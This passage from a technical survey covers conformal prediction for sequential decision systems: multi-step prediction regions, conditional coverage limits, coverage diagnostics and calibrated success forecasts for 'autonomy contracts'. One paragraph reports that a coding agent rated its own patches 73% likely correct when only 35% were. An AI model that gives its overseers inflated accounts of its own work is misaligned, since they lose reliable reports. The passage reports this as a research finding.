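and ĉ is the score with rank ⌈(1 − δ)(n − l + 1)⌉. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new run's total exceedance is at most ĉ. This method doesn't need σ̂_t, so all n − l runs outside the training set can serve for calibration. The inner band should have miss rate δ, because a wider band keeps the exceedances small. CTECI again replaces the quantile with an upper confidence bound.

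In StarCraft, most of the CTECI bounds were between 1 and 3 points, which is small compared with final totals that range over about 20 points. For tamarisk, the bounds stayed below 10 at miss rates of 0.05 and above, but ranged from 22 to 414 at a miss rate of 0.01. The bounds at 0.01 were still valid, since the measured coverage met its target, but a manager learns very little from being told that costs will stay within a band except for a total excess of up to 414. Dietterich and Hostetler conclude that the quantile bands no longer describe the policy's behaviour at that miss rate.

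The running total probably makes the problem worse. If an early setback keeps the cost 9 units above the band for the remaining 45 steps, the sum includes the same 9 units 45 times, for a total of 405. A user who records each step's cost separately would count the setback once.

### Choosing the weights by optimisation

SBox divides the error at each step by its standard deviation, which amounts to giving the step a weight of 1/σ̂_t. This is a convenient choice, but nothing makes it the best one. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, instead choose the weights by optimisation. Let R_t be the distance between the predicted and actual value at step t. The score of a run is

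R = max( w_1R_1, …, w_HR_H ),

and if C is the calibrated quantile of this score, the prediction region at step t is a ball of radius C/w_t around the prediction. A large weight therefore means a small region.

The calibration runs have to be split in two, because using the same runs to choose the weights and to calculate C would void the guarantee. On the first part, an optimiser searches for non-negative weights that sum to 1 and minimise the (1 − δ)-quantile of R. Without a fixed sum, it could set every weight to zero. The second part is used to calculate C in the usual way.

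Standard software can find the weights once the maximum and the quantile in the problem are rewritten. The maximum becomes a list of inequalities, R ≥ w_tR_t for every step. The quantile is the value that minimises the pinball loss, and Lindemann and colleagues also write this minimisation as a linear program in their survey. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the simplified problem has the same optimal value as the original. Solving it took about 0.2 seconds in their pedestrian example.

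Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method on forecasts of simulated pedestrians' positions over 20 steps and of an F-16 fighter's altitude over 25 steps, with a joint coverage target of 95% and 100 random divisions of the data. For the pedestrians, the average joint coverage was 95.6%, against 99.5% for the Bonferroni correction. For the F-16, it was 95.3% against 99.3%. The method's regions were smaller than Bonferroni's in both cases, and the improvement was greater for the pedestrians. They attribute this to a longer tail of large errors in the pedestrian forecasts. With 20 steps, the Bonferroni correction uses the 99.75% quantile of the error at each step, which is far above the 95% quantile when the tail is long.

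Using more runs to set the weights leaves fewer for calibration. In the F-16 example, raising the number from 100 to 400 out of 1,000 made the regions slightly smaller, but with fewer calibration runs, the coverage varied more from one split of the data to the next.

The optimiser minimises C, which is not quite what a user would choose to minimise. If r_t = C/w_t is the radius at step t, then C = 1/(1/r_1 + … + 1/r_H), because the weights sum to 1. Small radii dominate this expression. With two steps, radii of 1 and 10 give C = 0.91, while radii of 2 and 4 give C = 1.33. Minimising C therefore favours the first pair, although its average radius is nearly twice as large.

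Pang and Margellos minimise the average radius directly. They replace the weights with an offset r_t for each step. Using the first part of the calibration data, they search for the offsets with the smallest sum for which the required share of runs stays within r_t of the prediction at every step. The score is then the largest value of R_t − r_t over the steps, and they add its calibrated quantile to every r_t.

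They compared the methods on four datasets, repeating each comparison for 50 random divisions into calibration and test runs. One dataset records simulated particles moving in a plane for 25 steps. The areas in the table are totals over all steps, and the copula method fits a model of how errors at different steps depend on each other:

| Method | Coverage at 85% target | Area | Coverage at 95% target | Area |
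|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni correction | 97.0% | 1.19 | 99.4% | 4.12 |
| Copula | 85.3% | 0.74 | 94.4% | 1.70 |
| Optimised weights | 85.4% | 0.69 | 95.5% | 1.05 |
| Optimised offsets | 85.8% | 0.59 | 95.4% | 0.88 |

The Bonferroni area more than triples between the two targets because, with only 500 calibration runs, a 95% target over 25 steps requires using the largest calibration error at every step. On a noisier version of the same dataset, the Bonferroni area at the 95% target was only 1.5 times that of the optimised offsets.

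Averaged over ten targets from 50% to 95%, offsets reduced the size of the regions by 14% to 17% compared with optimised weights on the four datasets. The percentages are for area for the particles and volume for a simulated drone, so the reductions in radius are smaller. For example, 16% less area is about 8% less radius. The optimised weights were at a disadvantage in the particle comparisons because the older method was too slow to use half of the calibration runs for choosing weights, so Pang and Margellos let it use a tenth. On the drone and Covid-19 data, where both methods had equal shares, the reductions were still 14% and 17%. The new optimisation was 14 to about 79,000 times faster at a target of 90%.

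Neither of these papers compares its method with SBox, whose weights need no optimisation. Both methods also give regions of the same size in every starting situation, whereas the size of SQBox's regions varies. Cleaveland and colleagues' method could be combined with SQBox, since it allows any measure of error at each step, including SQBox's exceedances.

The advantage of optimised weights over the Bonferroni correction can disappear. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) used each method to prove lower bounds on the probability that a learned policy stays safe. They used 1,000 calibration runs, 100 of them for the weights, and a miss rate of 0.1. The two methods gave nearly the same bound in most tasks, and the Bonferroni correction gave a better one for a drone moving in two dimensions.

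Ma and colleagues attribute the closeness of the two bands to errors being similar in size at all steps, which makes the best weights nearly equal. This can't fully explain it, because even with equal weights the method calibrates the largest error of a run at miss rate δ, while the correction calibrates every step at δ/H. The two bands are close only if these quantiles are close, for instance when the errors have short tails. A narrower band improves a safety bound only if the wider one would have touched an obstacle or crossed a limit.

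## Does the guarantee hold for the situation the system is in now?

SQBoxCI succeeded in StarCraft only on average over starting states. Dietterich and Hostetler sorted the test runs by starting state and compared the miss rates. If a 90% band worked equally well everywhere, about 10% of the runs from each starting state would leave it.

### Misses by starting state

For tamarisk, Dietterich and Hostetler grouped the starts by the number of invaded and native stretches and ran a one-sided binomial test on each of the 32 groups. Two groups probably had miss rates above 10%. One started with two invaded stretches, two native and three empty, and the other with seven native stretches, the best possible start. Chance alone would flag one or two of 32 groups, so they see very little evidence that the misses cluster.

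The group with seven native stretches looks more suspicious than that. It contained only three runs and all three left the band, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000 if the true miss rate is 10%. Such a start is also rare, occurring with probability (1/3)^7, or about 1 in 2,200. A training set of at most 2,000 runs would contain about one, so the quantile model's forecast for this start must be based mostly on runs from other starts.

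StarCraft was much worse. Blue has at least ten more units than Red in 21 of the 96 possible starting states (combinations of team sizes), which account for 22% of all battles. Of these 21 states, 13 had significantly too many misses. Dietterich and Hostetler conclude that it is unsafe to assume the StarCraft intervals' coverage holds in each starting state.

Vovk found similar unevenness in a spam filter that predicts a set of labels for each message. The permitted rate of missing the true label was 5%. Averaged over eight random splits of the data, the sets missed it for 6.7% of messages with few dollar signs and 2.9% of messages with many.

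### Why no method can prevent this in general

An input-conditional guarantee requires coverage of at least 1 − δ in each starting state. No useful method can provide this for every distribution. Vovk proved this in 2012, and *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) proves it in a closely related lemma. Vovk's version concerns starting states that have zero probability of recurring exactly, such as any exact value of a continuously varying temperature. If a method has the guarantee for all distributions, then in almost every such state it must return a set of infinite length with probability at least 1 − δ.

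One method that meets the requirement returns the whole number line with probability 1 − δ and the empty set otherwise. Its coverage is exactly 1 − δ in every state, but its forecasts contain no information about what the system will do.

The proof compares two worlds that the recorded runs cannot distinguish. Suppose that a method claims 90% coverage at every temperature, and that from a log of 299 trips it gives the breakfast robot an interval shorter than an hour at least 20% of the time when the temperature is near −3 °C. The proof then has three steps:

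1. Pick a range of temperatures near −3 °C so narrow that only one morning in a million falls inside it. The chance that any of the 299 trips started in this range is about 0.03%.
2. Imagine a second campus that is identical except within this range, where a trip is equally likely to last any time from zero to 1,000 hours. Logs from the two campuses almost always look the same, so on the second campus the method also returns an interval shorter than an hour almost 20% of the time.
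3. On the second campus, such an interval contains the actual duration at most once in 1,000 trips. The miss rate within the range is therefore nearly 20%, which contradicts the claimed 90% coverage.

The same argument works with any finite length instead of an hour and any probability above δ instead of 20%. A guarantee without assumptions has to hold even on a campus like the second one, which nobody expects to find.

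The theorem does not apply to states that recur. The tamarisk problem has 3^7 = 2,187 starting states, and an engineer could calibrate a separate interval for each using only runs that began there. A 90% interval needs at least nine calibration runs per state, or nearly 20,000 in total, but Dietterich and Hostetler used at most 2,000.

Assumptions about the distribution also help. Lei and Wasserman built prediction bands whose coverage approaches 1 − δ in every state as data accumulate, if the distribution is smooth enough. The smoothness condition excludes the second campus, where behaviour changes abruptly within a tiny range. Because the result is asymptotic, an engineer with 299 trips cannot use it to work out how far the coverage may fall short. Vovk also mentions useful intervals with input-conditional coverage for linear models with normally distributed noise, but few robots fit that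 description.

### Why a guarantee for every large group is also too much to ask

A user might accept poor forecasts in very rare situations if the guarantee held for every sizeable group of situations. Barber and colleagues studied a guarantee of this kind, which requires coverage of at least 1 − δ in every group of starting states that makes up at least a fraction p of all starts.

A stricter marginal guarantee can limit the miss rate to δ in any group that makes up at least a fraction p of runs. If the overall miss rate is at most δp, the miss rate within such a group is at most δp/p = δ. For δ = 0.05 and p = 0.1, this requires 99.5% coverage instead of 95%. The intervals become 43% wider if errors are normally distributed, and the smallest usable calibration set grows from 19 runs to 199.

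Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better when starting states never recur exactly. Let L(q) be the smallest possible average length of a prediction set with marginal coverage q, for someone who knows the true distribution. Any method with the group guarantee has an average length of at least

(1 − δ)/(1 − cδ) × L(1 − cδp)

for the most favourable c between 0 and 1. With c = 1, this is L(1 − δp), the length at the stricter marginal level. Smaller values of c correspond to using even wider sets but replacing some of them at random with the empty set, which nobody would want in practice.

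The guarantee is difficult to meet for "every group" because that includes groups nobody would think of defining. When each starting state occurs only once, the starting states of the runs with the most extreme outcomes could form a group, and the intervals would have to cover 95% of those runs as well.

The guarantee can be achieved if the groups are simple enough relative to the amount of data. For example, each group might consist of all situations within some distance of a given one. Whether these groups are simple enough depends on the number of features. Suppose a state has d continuous features, the log contains n runs, and the guarantee must hold for all exchangeable data. Restricting the groups to such neighbourhoods then brings no benefit if d is at least 2n + 1. For a robot that describes its situation by 10,000 continuous camera measurements, this happens with any log of fewer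 than 5,000 runs.

### Calibrating each group separately

The simplest remedy, called Mondrian conformal prediction, is to choose a few groups in advance and calibrate each one on its own runs. For a group with n_g calibration runs, the usual rank formula applies with n_g in place of n, and coverage is at least 1 − δ in each group. The groups can also depend on the outcome. For example, an engineer can calibrate runs that break a safety rule separately from those that do not.

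In Vovk's spam experiment, the ordinary method missed 3.6% of genuine emails and 9.1% of spam. Calibrating the two classes separately changed these rates to 5.1% and 5.2%, close to the 5% target.

To see the price, suppose that the breakfast robot's model makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 minutes on dry mornings and 8 minutes on icy ones, and that 20% of mornings are icy. With plenty of data, the 90% intervals would be:

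| Mornings | Pooled calibration | Coverage | Separate calibration | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry (80%) | ±5.6 min | 99.5% | ±3.3 min | 90% |
| Icy (20%) | ±5.6 min | 52% | ±13.2 min | 90% |
| Average | ±5.6 min | 90% | ±5.3 min | 90% |

Separate calibration slightly reduces the average interval width, because the large reduction on the frequent dry mornings outweighs the increase on icy ones. An owner who only sends the robot out on ice gets intervals more than twice as wide as before, because 90% coverage on ice requires that width.

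Calibrating separately for ice also leaves less data, since only about 20 of 99 calibration trips would be on ice. The rule then selects the 19th smallest of 20 scores, and the icy intervals are on average about 7% wider than with unlimited data. About 7% of such calibration sets would give a true coverage below 80% on ice, whereas a pooled set of 99 trips almost never gives an overall coverage that low.

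With one trip a day, the owner would have to record about 495 mornings to collect the 99 icy ones that a 99% interval requires. Vovk recommends keeping the typical group above about 100 cases.

Dietterich and Hostetler suggest calibrating separately for the region where the StarCraft misses cluster, but they did not test this. It seems feasible, since the region would have about 440 of the 2,000 calibration runs (22%). An engineer who tries it should define the region without looking at the calibration scores and then check the new coverage on fresh runs, because the problem will look worse than it is in the runs used to find the region if some of it was due to chance.

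### Learning the groups from data

Engineers can easily define groups by ice or unit counts, but they may not know in advance which situations make a model unreliable. OCULAR, the method in *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (Marques and Berenson, 2026), learns the groups instead. It calibrates a simple model that predicts a robot's next state as a normal distribution. The true motion may vary more than the model predicts, for example when a car drives fast on ice.

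OCULAR uses recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a camera and depth observation, and the next state. It divides them into two parts:

1. On the first part, a neural network learns to compress the observations into a few numbers. A decision tree then splits the combinations of velocity, action and compressed observation into regions where the model's errors are of similar size.
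2. The second part passes through the finished tree, and split conformal prediction calculates a separate threshold for each of the tree's end points, called leaves.

Before the robot acts, the tree assigns the situation to a leaf, and the leaf's threshold widens or narrows the predicted distribution. The prediction region contains the next state with probability at least 1 − δ, averaged over the situations in each leaf.

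An earlier method that Marques and Berenson cite used the robot's position on the map as one of its inputs. A car calibrated that way would have to drive over a new road to find out which stretches are slippery. With camera features, the car can use data from ice on one road in its forecast for another. In simulations of a simple moving robot, OCULAR matched the safety and performance of methods calibrated in the test environment, without using any data from that environment.

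This transfer depends on ice being equally slippery everywhere, as Marques and Berenson assume, and on the calibration transitions being exchangeable with the new one. If the car has never driven on ice, no leaf will represent ice. The guarantee also covers only one step at a time. It still holds only on average within each leaf, so a leaf that mixes thin ice with wet asphalt could have the same problem as the pooled interval for the breakfast robot.

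### Overlapping groups and changed mixtures of situations

A morning can be icy, dark and crowded at once. Calibrating each group separately requires groups that do not overlap, so ten yes-or-no conditions would produce 1,024 combinations. A 90% interval for every combination would need more than 9,200 calibration runs in total, even if all combinations were equally common.

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, avoid this by rewriting the input-conditional guarantee. Coverage equals 1 − δ in every starting state exactly when

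E[ f(s_0) × (1{b is in the interval} − (1 − δ)) ] = 0

for every function f of the starting state, where 1{…} is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. Since no useful method can satisfy this for all f, the user chooses a smaller class of functions. If the class contains only constants, the condition is the ordinary marginal guarantee. Adding a function that is 1 on icy mornings and 0 on others requires correct coverage on ice, and further functions can do the same for darkness and crowds.

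The method replaces the single correction Q with a correction that varies with the situation. For three overlapping groups, it would be

Q(s_0) = β_0 + β_1 × icy + β_2 × dark + β_3 × crowded,

where each condition is 1 or 0. The coefficients minimise the pinball loss on the calibration scores together with a trial score for the new run. A possible outcome belongs to the prediction set if its own score is no larger than the resulting Q(s_0). With β_0 alone, the calculation gives the same quantile as split conformal prediction.

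For a collection of m groups, the coverage in a group with share p lies between 1 − δ and

1 − δ + m/((n + 1)p).

Suppose the engineer uses the ten conditions plus the group of all mornings, so that m = 11, and has 1,999 calibration runs. A condition that holds on 20% of mornings then has coverage between 90% and 92.75%. For a condition that holds on only 1% of mornings, the upper limit exceeds 100%, so it doesn't restrict how much wider than necessary the intervals can be. A randomised version has exactly 90% coverage in every group. Neither version guarantees coverage for mornings that are both icy and dark unless the engineer adds that combination as a group.

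A non-negative f can also describe a change in how often situations occur. Suppose icy mornings rise from 20% to 50% of mornings in January. Their weight is then 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and the weight of dry mornings is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. If the class includes separate functions for icy and dry mornings, it includes this weighting and every other mixture of the two, so the 90% guarantee still holds in January. The guarantee may fail if the robot's behaviour on ice changes.

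Gibbs and colleagues tested this on simulated data with five bell-shaped weightings, each emphasising a different range of the input. Their intervals had the intended coverage without a shift and under the two weightings they examined, whereas split conformal prediction gave intervals of the same width everywhere. For very flexible classes of functions, exact coverage is again impossible, but the method can estimate the coverage under a given weighting. In one simulated example, these estimates matched the observed coverage.

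*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes this approach as a partial way around the impossibility result. The approach's main weakness is the choice of class. According to *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), choosing the class requires precise knowledge of the changes to expect, and the prediction sets may be so large that they are less useful in practice. The approach also needs a separate threshold for each forecast, whereas split conformal prediction calculates Q once.

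### Giving more weight to similar runs

Groups have sharp edges, so a morning at −0.1 °C and one at +0.1 °C might receive quite different intervals. Guan (2021), in *Localized Conformal Prediction*, instead weights each calibration run by its similarity to the new one, for example with

w_i = exp( −d(s_0, s_i)/h ),

where d is a measure of the difference between two starting states and h is the bandwidth. A small h gives nearly all the weight to close matches. The method then takes a quantile of the weighted scores, with the unknown score of the new run treated as infinite and given a weight of 1.

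Using the 1 − δ quantile directly can give an infinite interval or too little coverage. The interval is infinite when there are too few similar runs. With δ = 0.05, the weights of the calibration runs must add up to at least 19 for it to be finite, and 19 is also the minimum number of calibration runs for an ordinary 95% interval. Guan constructs an example where the shortfall in coverage can be arbitrarily large. The full method therefore adjusts the quantile level. It applies the same weighted rule to each calibration run and chooses the smallest level that would cover at least 1 − δ of all the runs, including the new one.

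This restores the marginal guarantee for any distribution. Coverage near a particular state still depends on assumptions, such as smoothness and enough nearby data. How we measure the difference between states also matters, particularly with many features, because two mornings may differ in dozens of irrelevant ways and still be equally slippery.

Guan simulated the trade-off with 1,000 calibration points and a 95% target. In one setting, the spread of outcomes grew with the distance from the centre of the data. Localizing the intervals with an automatically chosen bandwidth reduced their average length from 4.26 to 3.15, excluding the 1% of intervals that were infinite. With the smallest bandwidth, 29% were infinite. When the spread was the same everywhere, localization did not help, and the average length was 3.86 with it and 3.81 without it.

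Localization also added little to conformalized quantile regression. On four real datasets, it changed the average interval length by at most 0.01, presumably because the quantile model had already captured most of the variation in spread. On two Facebook datasets, localizing simple absolute errors gave shorter intervals than conformalized quantile regression. These comparisons used average coverage and length, so they do not show how even the coverage was.

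Guan thinks it is a matter of judgement whether infinite intervals are a defect. They could be useful for a robot, since its owner would learn from an infinite interval that the log contains too few similar trips. But a planner that needs a finite safety margin at every moment could not use such an interval.

### Measuring coverage when each state occurs once

After applying one of these remedies, an engineer will want to know whether coverage is now even across states. They cannot measure coverage in one state directly by counting hits, because each test run yields only a hit or a miss and, when states are continuous, no two runs start from the same state.

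A common solution is to cluster the test runs by their features and calculate the coverage in each cluster. The coverage gap is the average absolute difference between these values and the target. This measure needs many runs per cluster. With 50 runs in each, a method with exactly 90% coverage everywhere would still show a gap of about 3.4 percentage points by chance. Clusters that mix easy and hard situations can hide failures, because coverage above the target in the easy ones can offset coverage below it in the hard ones. Dietterich and Hostetler's check could have missed failures this way, because it counted the invaded stretches of river but ignored where they were, even though seeds from upstream plants spread most effectively.

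Another measure, worst-slab coverage, searches many slices of the feature space for the one with the lowest coverage. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) note in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* that when test data are scarce, this measure makes coverage look worse than it is. A search over enough slices will find one that has many misses by chance.

Braun and colleagues treat the problem as a prediction task instead. They label each test run 1 if the interval contained the outcome and 0 if it did not, and then train a classifier to predict this label from the starting state. If coverage really is 1 − δ everywhere, no classifier can do better on average than always predicting the probability 1 − δ. A classifier that does better has found situations where the coverage is wrong. Their measure, the excess risk of the target coverage (ERT), is

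ERT = average loss of the constant 1 − δ − average loss of the classifier.

The expected loss must be lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one, as it is for the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. Cross-validation keeps the classifier from being tested on the runs it was trained on. Otherwise it could memorise which runs were misses and appear to reveal a problem where none exists.

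With squared loss and a perfect classifier, ERT equals the average squared difference between the coverage in each state and the target. In the breakfast example, pooled calibration covers 99.5% of dry trips and 52% of icy ones. Always predicting 0.9 gives an average loss of 0.090. A classifier that predicts 0.995 for dry trips and 0.52 for icy ones has an average loss of 0.054, and ERT is the difference, 0.036. With a different loss, ERT equals the average absolute difference between coverage and target, which is 15 percentage points here.

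In an illustration, Braun and colleagues used a small neural network as the classifier. The estimated average absolute difference was 0.076 for a conformal method that ignored differences between situations, and nearer zero for prediction sets with more even coverage across situations. In their experiments, modern classifiers detected uneven coverage much better than the simple groupings used to calculate the coverage gap.

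A low ERT is weaker evidence than a high one. Apart from random variation in the test sample, an imperfect classifier underestimates the true value, so an estimate near zero may only mean the classifier failed to find the pattern. This is a particular concern for physical robots, because 50 test runs with a 90% interval will contain only about five misses to learn from. Dietterich and Hostetler's 5,000 simulated battles would contain about 500 misses at the same target, and a classifier given the two team sizes could probably have found the lopsided battles without anyone suspecting them first.

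## How likely is the system to meet a goal the user sets?

A prediction interval gives the user a range for a probability they choose. Often the user already has a range in mind and needs the probability. For example, if the owner of the breakfast robot has a lecture in half an hour, they need to know how likely the robot is to be back within 30 minutes. In Guyer and Dietterich's method, the user sets a target range from y⁻ to y⁺ for the behaviour summary at the horizon. At every time step, the system gives the probability that the summary will fall within that range, given the system's present state.

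### The autonomy contract

This probability is the basis of what Guyer and Dietterich call an "autonomy contract". The system acts alone, but it has to report to the user as soon as the probability of success falls below an agreed threshold, for example 0.99. The report must come early enough to be of use. A StarCraft player can send reinforcements to a battle that is going badly, and a conservation manager can ask for a bigger budget, but neither can do anything after the final step. (Whether people respond well to such alarms is a separate matter.)

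The right threshold for raising an alarm depends on how much worse a failure is than an interruption. If answering an alarm always prevents the failure, and a failure is 100 times as bad as an interruption, an alarm is worth raising whenever the probability of failure exceeds 1 in 100. This calculation only works if the system succeeds 99 times in 100 when the forecast probability of success is 0.99, so forecasts that only rank risky situations above safe ones aren't enough.

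If we knew the true distribution F(y | s) of the behaviour summary from state s, the probability of meeting the goal would be F(y⁺ | s) − F(y⁻ | s). Quantile models only approximate F, so one idea is to run conformalized quantile regression (CQR) backwards by searching for the miss rate whose corrected interval matches the target.

### Why CQR does not run backwards

Guyer and Dietterich show with a counterexample that such a miss rate may not be unique. Suppose the breakfast robot's model gives a raw 80% interval of 20 to 28 minutes for this morning and a raw 90% interval of 18 to 30. On the calibration trips, the raw 80% intervals contained the actual duration too rarely, so CQR widens them by a minute at each end, which gives 19 to 29 minutes for this morning. The raw 90% intervals contained it too often, so CQR narrows them by a minute at each end, which also gives 19 to 29 minutes.

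| Target coverage | Raw interval (min) | Correction at each end | Corrected interval (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 to 28 | +1 | 19 to 29 |
| 90% | 18 to 30 | −1 | 19 to 29 |

An owner who asks for the probability of a trip between 19 and 29 minutes could be told either 80% or 90%. Both coverage guarantees can still hold, because each is an average over all mornings and the two intervals may differ on other mornings. A slightly larger correction to the 90% interval would even put it inside the 80% interval. This happens because the method calculates a separate correction in minutes for each miss rate, and nothing keeps the corrected quantiles in order.

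### Moving the correction to the probabilities

The method that Guyer and Dietterich propose is probability-space conformalized quantile regression (PCQR). It leaves the predicted quantiles alone and corrects the choice of which quantiles to use. Let F̂ be the model's estimate of F. For each calibration run i, with starting state s_i and actual value b_i, compute

u_i = F̂(b_i | s_i),

the predicted probability of a value no larger than the one that occurred. The nonconformity score is |½ − u_i|, which is small for a run that ended near its predicted median and close to ½ for one that ended in a predicted tail. If c is the score with rank ⌈(1 − δ)(n + 1)⌉, the interval for a new run extends from the predicted (½ − c)-quantile to the predicted (½ + c)-quantile.

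For example, c = 0.47 at a 90% target means that the engineer should use the model's 0.03 and 0.97 quantiles instead of its 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles, because the latter give intervals that are too narrow. A stricter target never gives a smaller c, so intervals for different targets always nest. PCQR has the same marginal guarantee as CQR, but it requires F̂ to be continuous and strictly increasing. Its intervals also cannot extend beyond the range of outcomes that are possible under the model, whereas CQR can add minutes to either end.

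Running PCQR backwards is a matter of counting. The calibrated distribution function is

F_cal(y | s) = (number of calibration runs with u_i < F̂(y | s), plus ½) / (n + 1).

The estimated probability of ending in the target range is F_cal(y⁺ | s) − F_cal(y⁻ | s), with bounds 1/(n + 1) below and above it.

Suppose there are 99 calibration trips and the target is 15 to 30 minutes. For this morning's trip, the model gives a probability of 0.04 of taking under 15 minutes and 0.97 of taking under 30, so the uncorrected estimate is 0.93. Among the calibration trips, 8 have a u_i below 0.04 and 93 have one below 0.97. The corrected values are 8.5/100 = 0.085 and 93.5/100 = 0.935. The corrected estimate is therefore 0.85, with bounds of 0.84 and 0.86.

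These bounds allow only for the coarseness of counting in hundredths. They are not a confidence interval, though users could easily mistake them for one. Another set of 99 trips would give different counts, and this variation gives the estimate a standard deviation of about 0.036. With 2,500 calibration runs, the standard deviation falls to about 0.007.

The correction closely resembles one that Kuleshov and co-workers published in 2018 for predicted distributions. The 2018 method had no finite-sample guarantee. *Modular Conformal Calibration* (2022) added one, which bounds the calibration error by 1/(n + 1).

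### Results in StarCraft and tamarisk

Guyer and Dietterich tested both directions in the StarCraft battles and the tamarisk-infested river network. For each task they sampled 10,000 episodes and randomly split them five times into 2,500 for training, 2,500 for calibration and 5,000 for testing. They trained a separate quantile regression forest for each time step as the underlying model. When computed at the start of each episode with a target of 80%, PCQR intervals contained the final reward in 80.32% of StarCraft test episodes and 79.89% of tamarisk ones.

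For the inverse method, the target range ran from the 0.1-quantile to the 0.9-quantile of the final rewards in the test episodes. At each step, the method subtracted the reward collected so far from both ends of the target and estimated the probability that the remaining reward would fall within the adjusted range.

A single forecast of 0.7 can't be right or wrong, so researchers group forecasts of similar size and compare each group's average forecast with its share of successes. A reliability diagram plots these pairs. Points on the diagonal indicate perfect calibration, and points below it indicate forecasts that are too optimistic. The expected calibration error summarises the diagram in one number:

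calibration error = Σ_k (n_k/N) × |average forecast in group k − share of successes in group k|,

where n_k of the N forecasts fall into group k. With 30 groups and the forecasts from all time steps pooled, the calibration error was 0.013 in StarCraft and 0.004 in tamarisk, and both reliability diagrams stayed close to the diagonal.

Forecasts for individual episodes changed a lot. Most reached 0 or 1 by the next-to-last step, when little was left to decide. In tamarisk, some jumped when a native plant died in an episode whose total cost was near one end of the target. A few never settled, because the tiny random noise that Guyer and Dietterich added to break ties determined whether the total fell within the target. Widening the target by 0.00001 at each end would have prevented this.

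### Calibrated but uninformative

These calibration errors are low, but a forecaster that ignored the battle could have matched them. The target range was constructed so that 80% of the test episodes ended inside it, so a constant forecast of 0.8 would have had a calibration error of zero at every step. The average forecast in the experiments stayed close to 0.8 throughout, which is necessary for good calibration, but the constant forecast also meets this condition.

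The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), does distinguish the two. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, apply it to forecasts made during a task and split it into two parts. If η(p) is the actual success rate among runs with forecast p, then

Brier score = E[(p − η(p))²] + E[η(p)(1 − η(p))].

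The first part measures miscalibration. The second is small when the forecasts separate runs that nearly always succeed from runs that nearly always fail. To see how the two parts interact, suppose the breakfast robot meets its deadline on 90% of dry mornings and 40% of icy ones, and 20% of mornings are icy. Its overall success rate is then 80%.

| Forecast on dry mornings | Forecast on icy mornings | Calibration error | Brier score |
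|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.160 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.120 |
| 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.092 | 0.128 |

The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated but useless for an autonomy contract, because it raises an alarm either every morning or never. The third is the worst calibrated, but it would warn the owner about ice. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues compared predictors trained on robot runs against a constant forecast equal to the average success rate. Several of the conventionally trained predictors did little or no better than the constant.

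AI coding agents are a more extreme case. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex review its own finished patches for 100 software tasks and estimate the probability that each was correct. Its average estimate was 73%, but only 35% of the patches were correct. Platt scaling, which passes every estimate through a fitted S-shaped curve, reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. The curve does not change the order of the estimates, so a correct patch still had only a 58% chance of receiving a higher estimate than an incorrect one, compared with 50% for guessing.

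In the StarCraft and tamarisk experiments, individual forecasts moved towards 0 and 1, which is good evidence that they were informative by the end. It is harder to say how informative they were early on, when an alarm is most useful. In most tamarisk episodes the total cost settled within the first five of the 50 steps, so the pooled calibration error mostly reflects forecasts made when the outcome was nearly decided.

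*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) separates three reasons why a forecast may be higher in successful runs: the task is easy, the run is near its end, or this particular attempt is going well. The study trained a language-model agent for simulated household tasks to give its probability of eventual success at each step. Training reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12. From the first step, the trained agent's forecasts distinguished the tasks it would fail from those it would complete, but they were much worse at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task. For the breakfast robot, such a forecast would reflect the danger of ice, which the owner could learn from a weather report, but would often miss that today's trip is going wrong. Checking the forecast again during the trip is justified only if it reflects how that trip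 is going.

The StarCraft and tamarisk results include no comparison of PCQR with the forests' own distribution estimates, which give a probability for any target range without a correction. Guyer and Dietterich leave that comparison to future work, so we don't know how much of the good calibration came from PCQR.

### A target that stays fixed

The theorem behind the inverse method gives a weaker guarantee than a user might expect. If we insert the actual outcome b into F_cal, the result is at most β with a probability within 1/(2n + 2) of β, for every β between 0 and 1. The threshold here is the outcome itself, which varies from run to run. Guyer and Dietterich point out that the guarantee doesn't hold for any particular target range, state or calibration set.

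For a fixed deadline, the error can be large. Take again the breakfast robot whose errors have a standard deviation of 2 minutes on dry mornings and 8 on icy ones, and suppose that its trips average 24 and 34 minutes. The model predicts the averages correctly but assumes the same spread on all mornings. With plenty of calibration data, the inverse method then gives these probabilities of a trip under 30 minutes:

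| Mornings | Estimated probability | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| Dry (80%) | 95% | 99.9% |
| Icy (20%) | 8% | 31% |
| Average | 78% | 86% |

The theorem holds here, but the forecasts for this deadline are wrong even on average over all mornings. A better model of the spread would fix this. The low calibration errors in the experiments suggest that the forests were good enough for the one target range tested in each task, but they are little evidence of how well the forests would handle an extreme target, such as winning a battle without losing a unit.

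Allen, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of calibration in *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees*. Standard conformal methods for whole distributions provide probabilistic calibration, the kind in the theorem. Forecasts for a fixed deadline need threshold calibration, which means that of the runs given a 95% chance of finishing by the deadline, 95% should do so. The paper proposes two methods with stronger guarantees.

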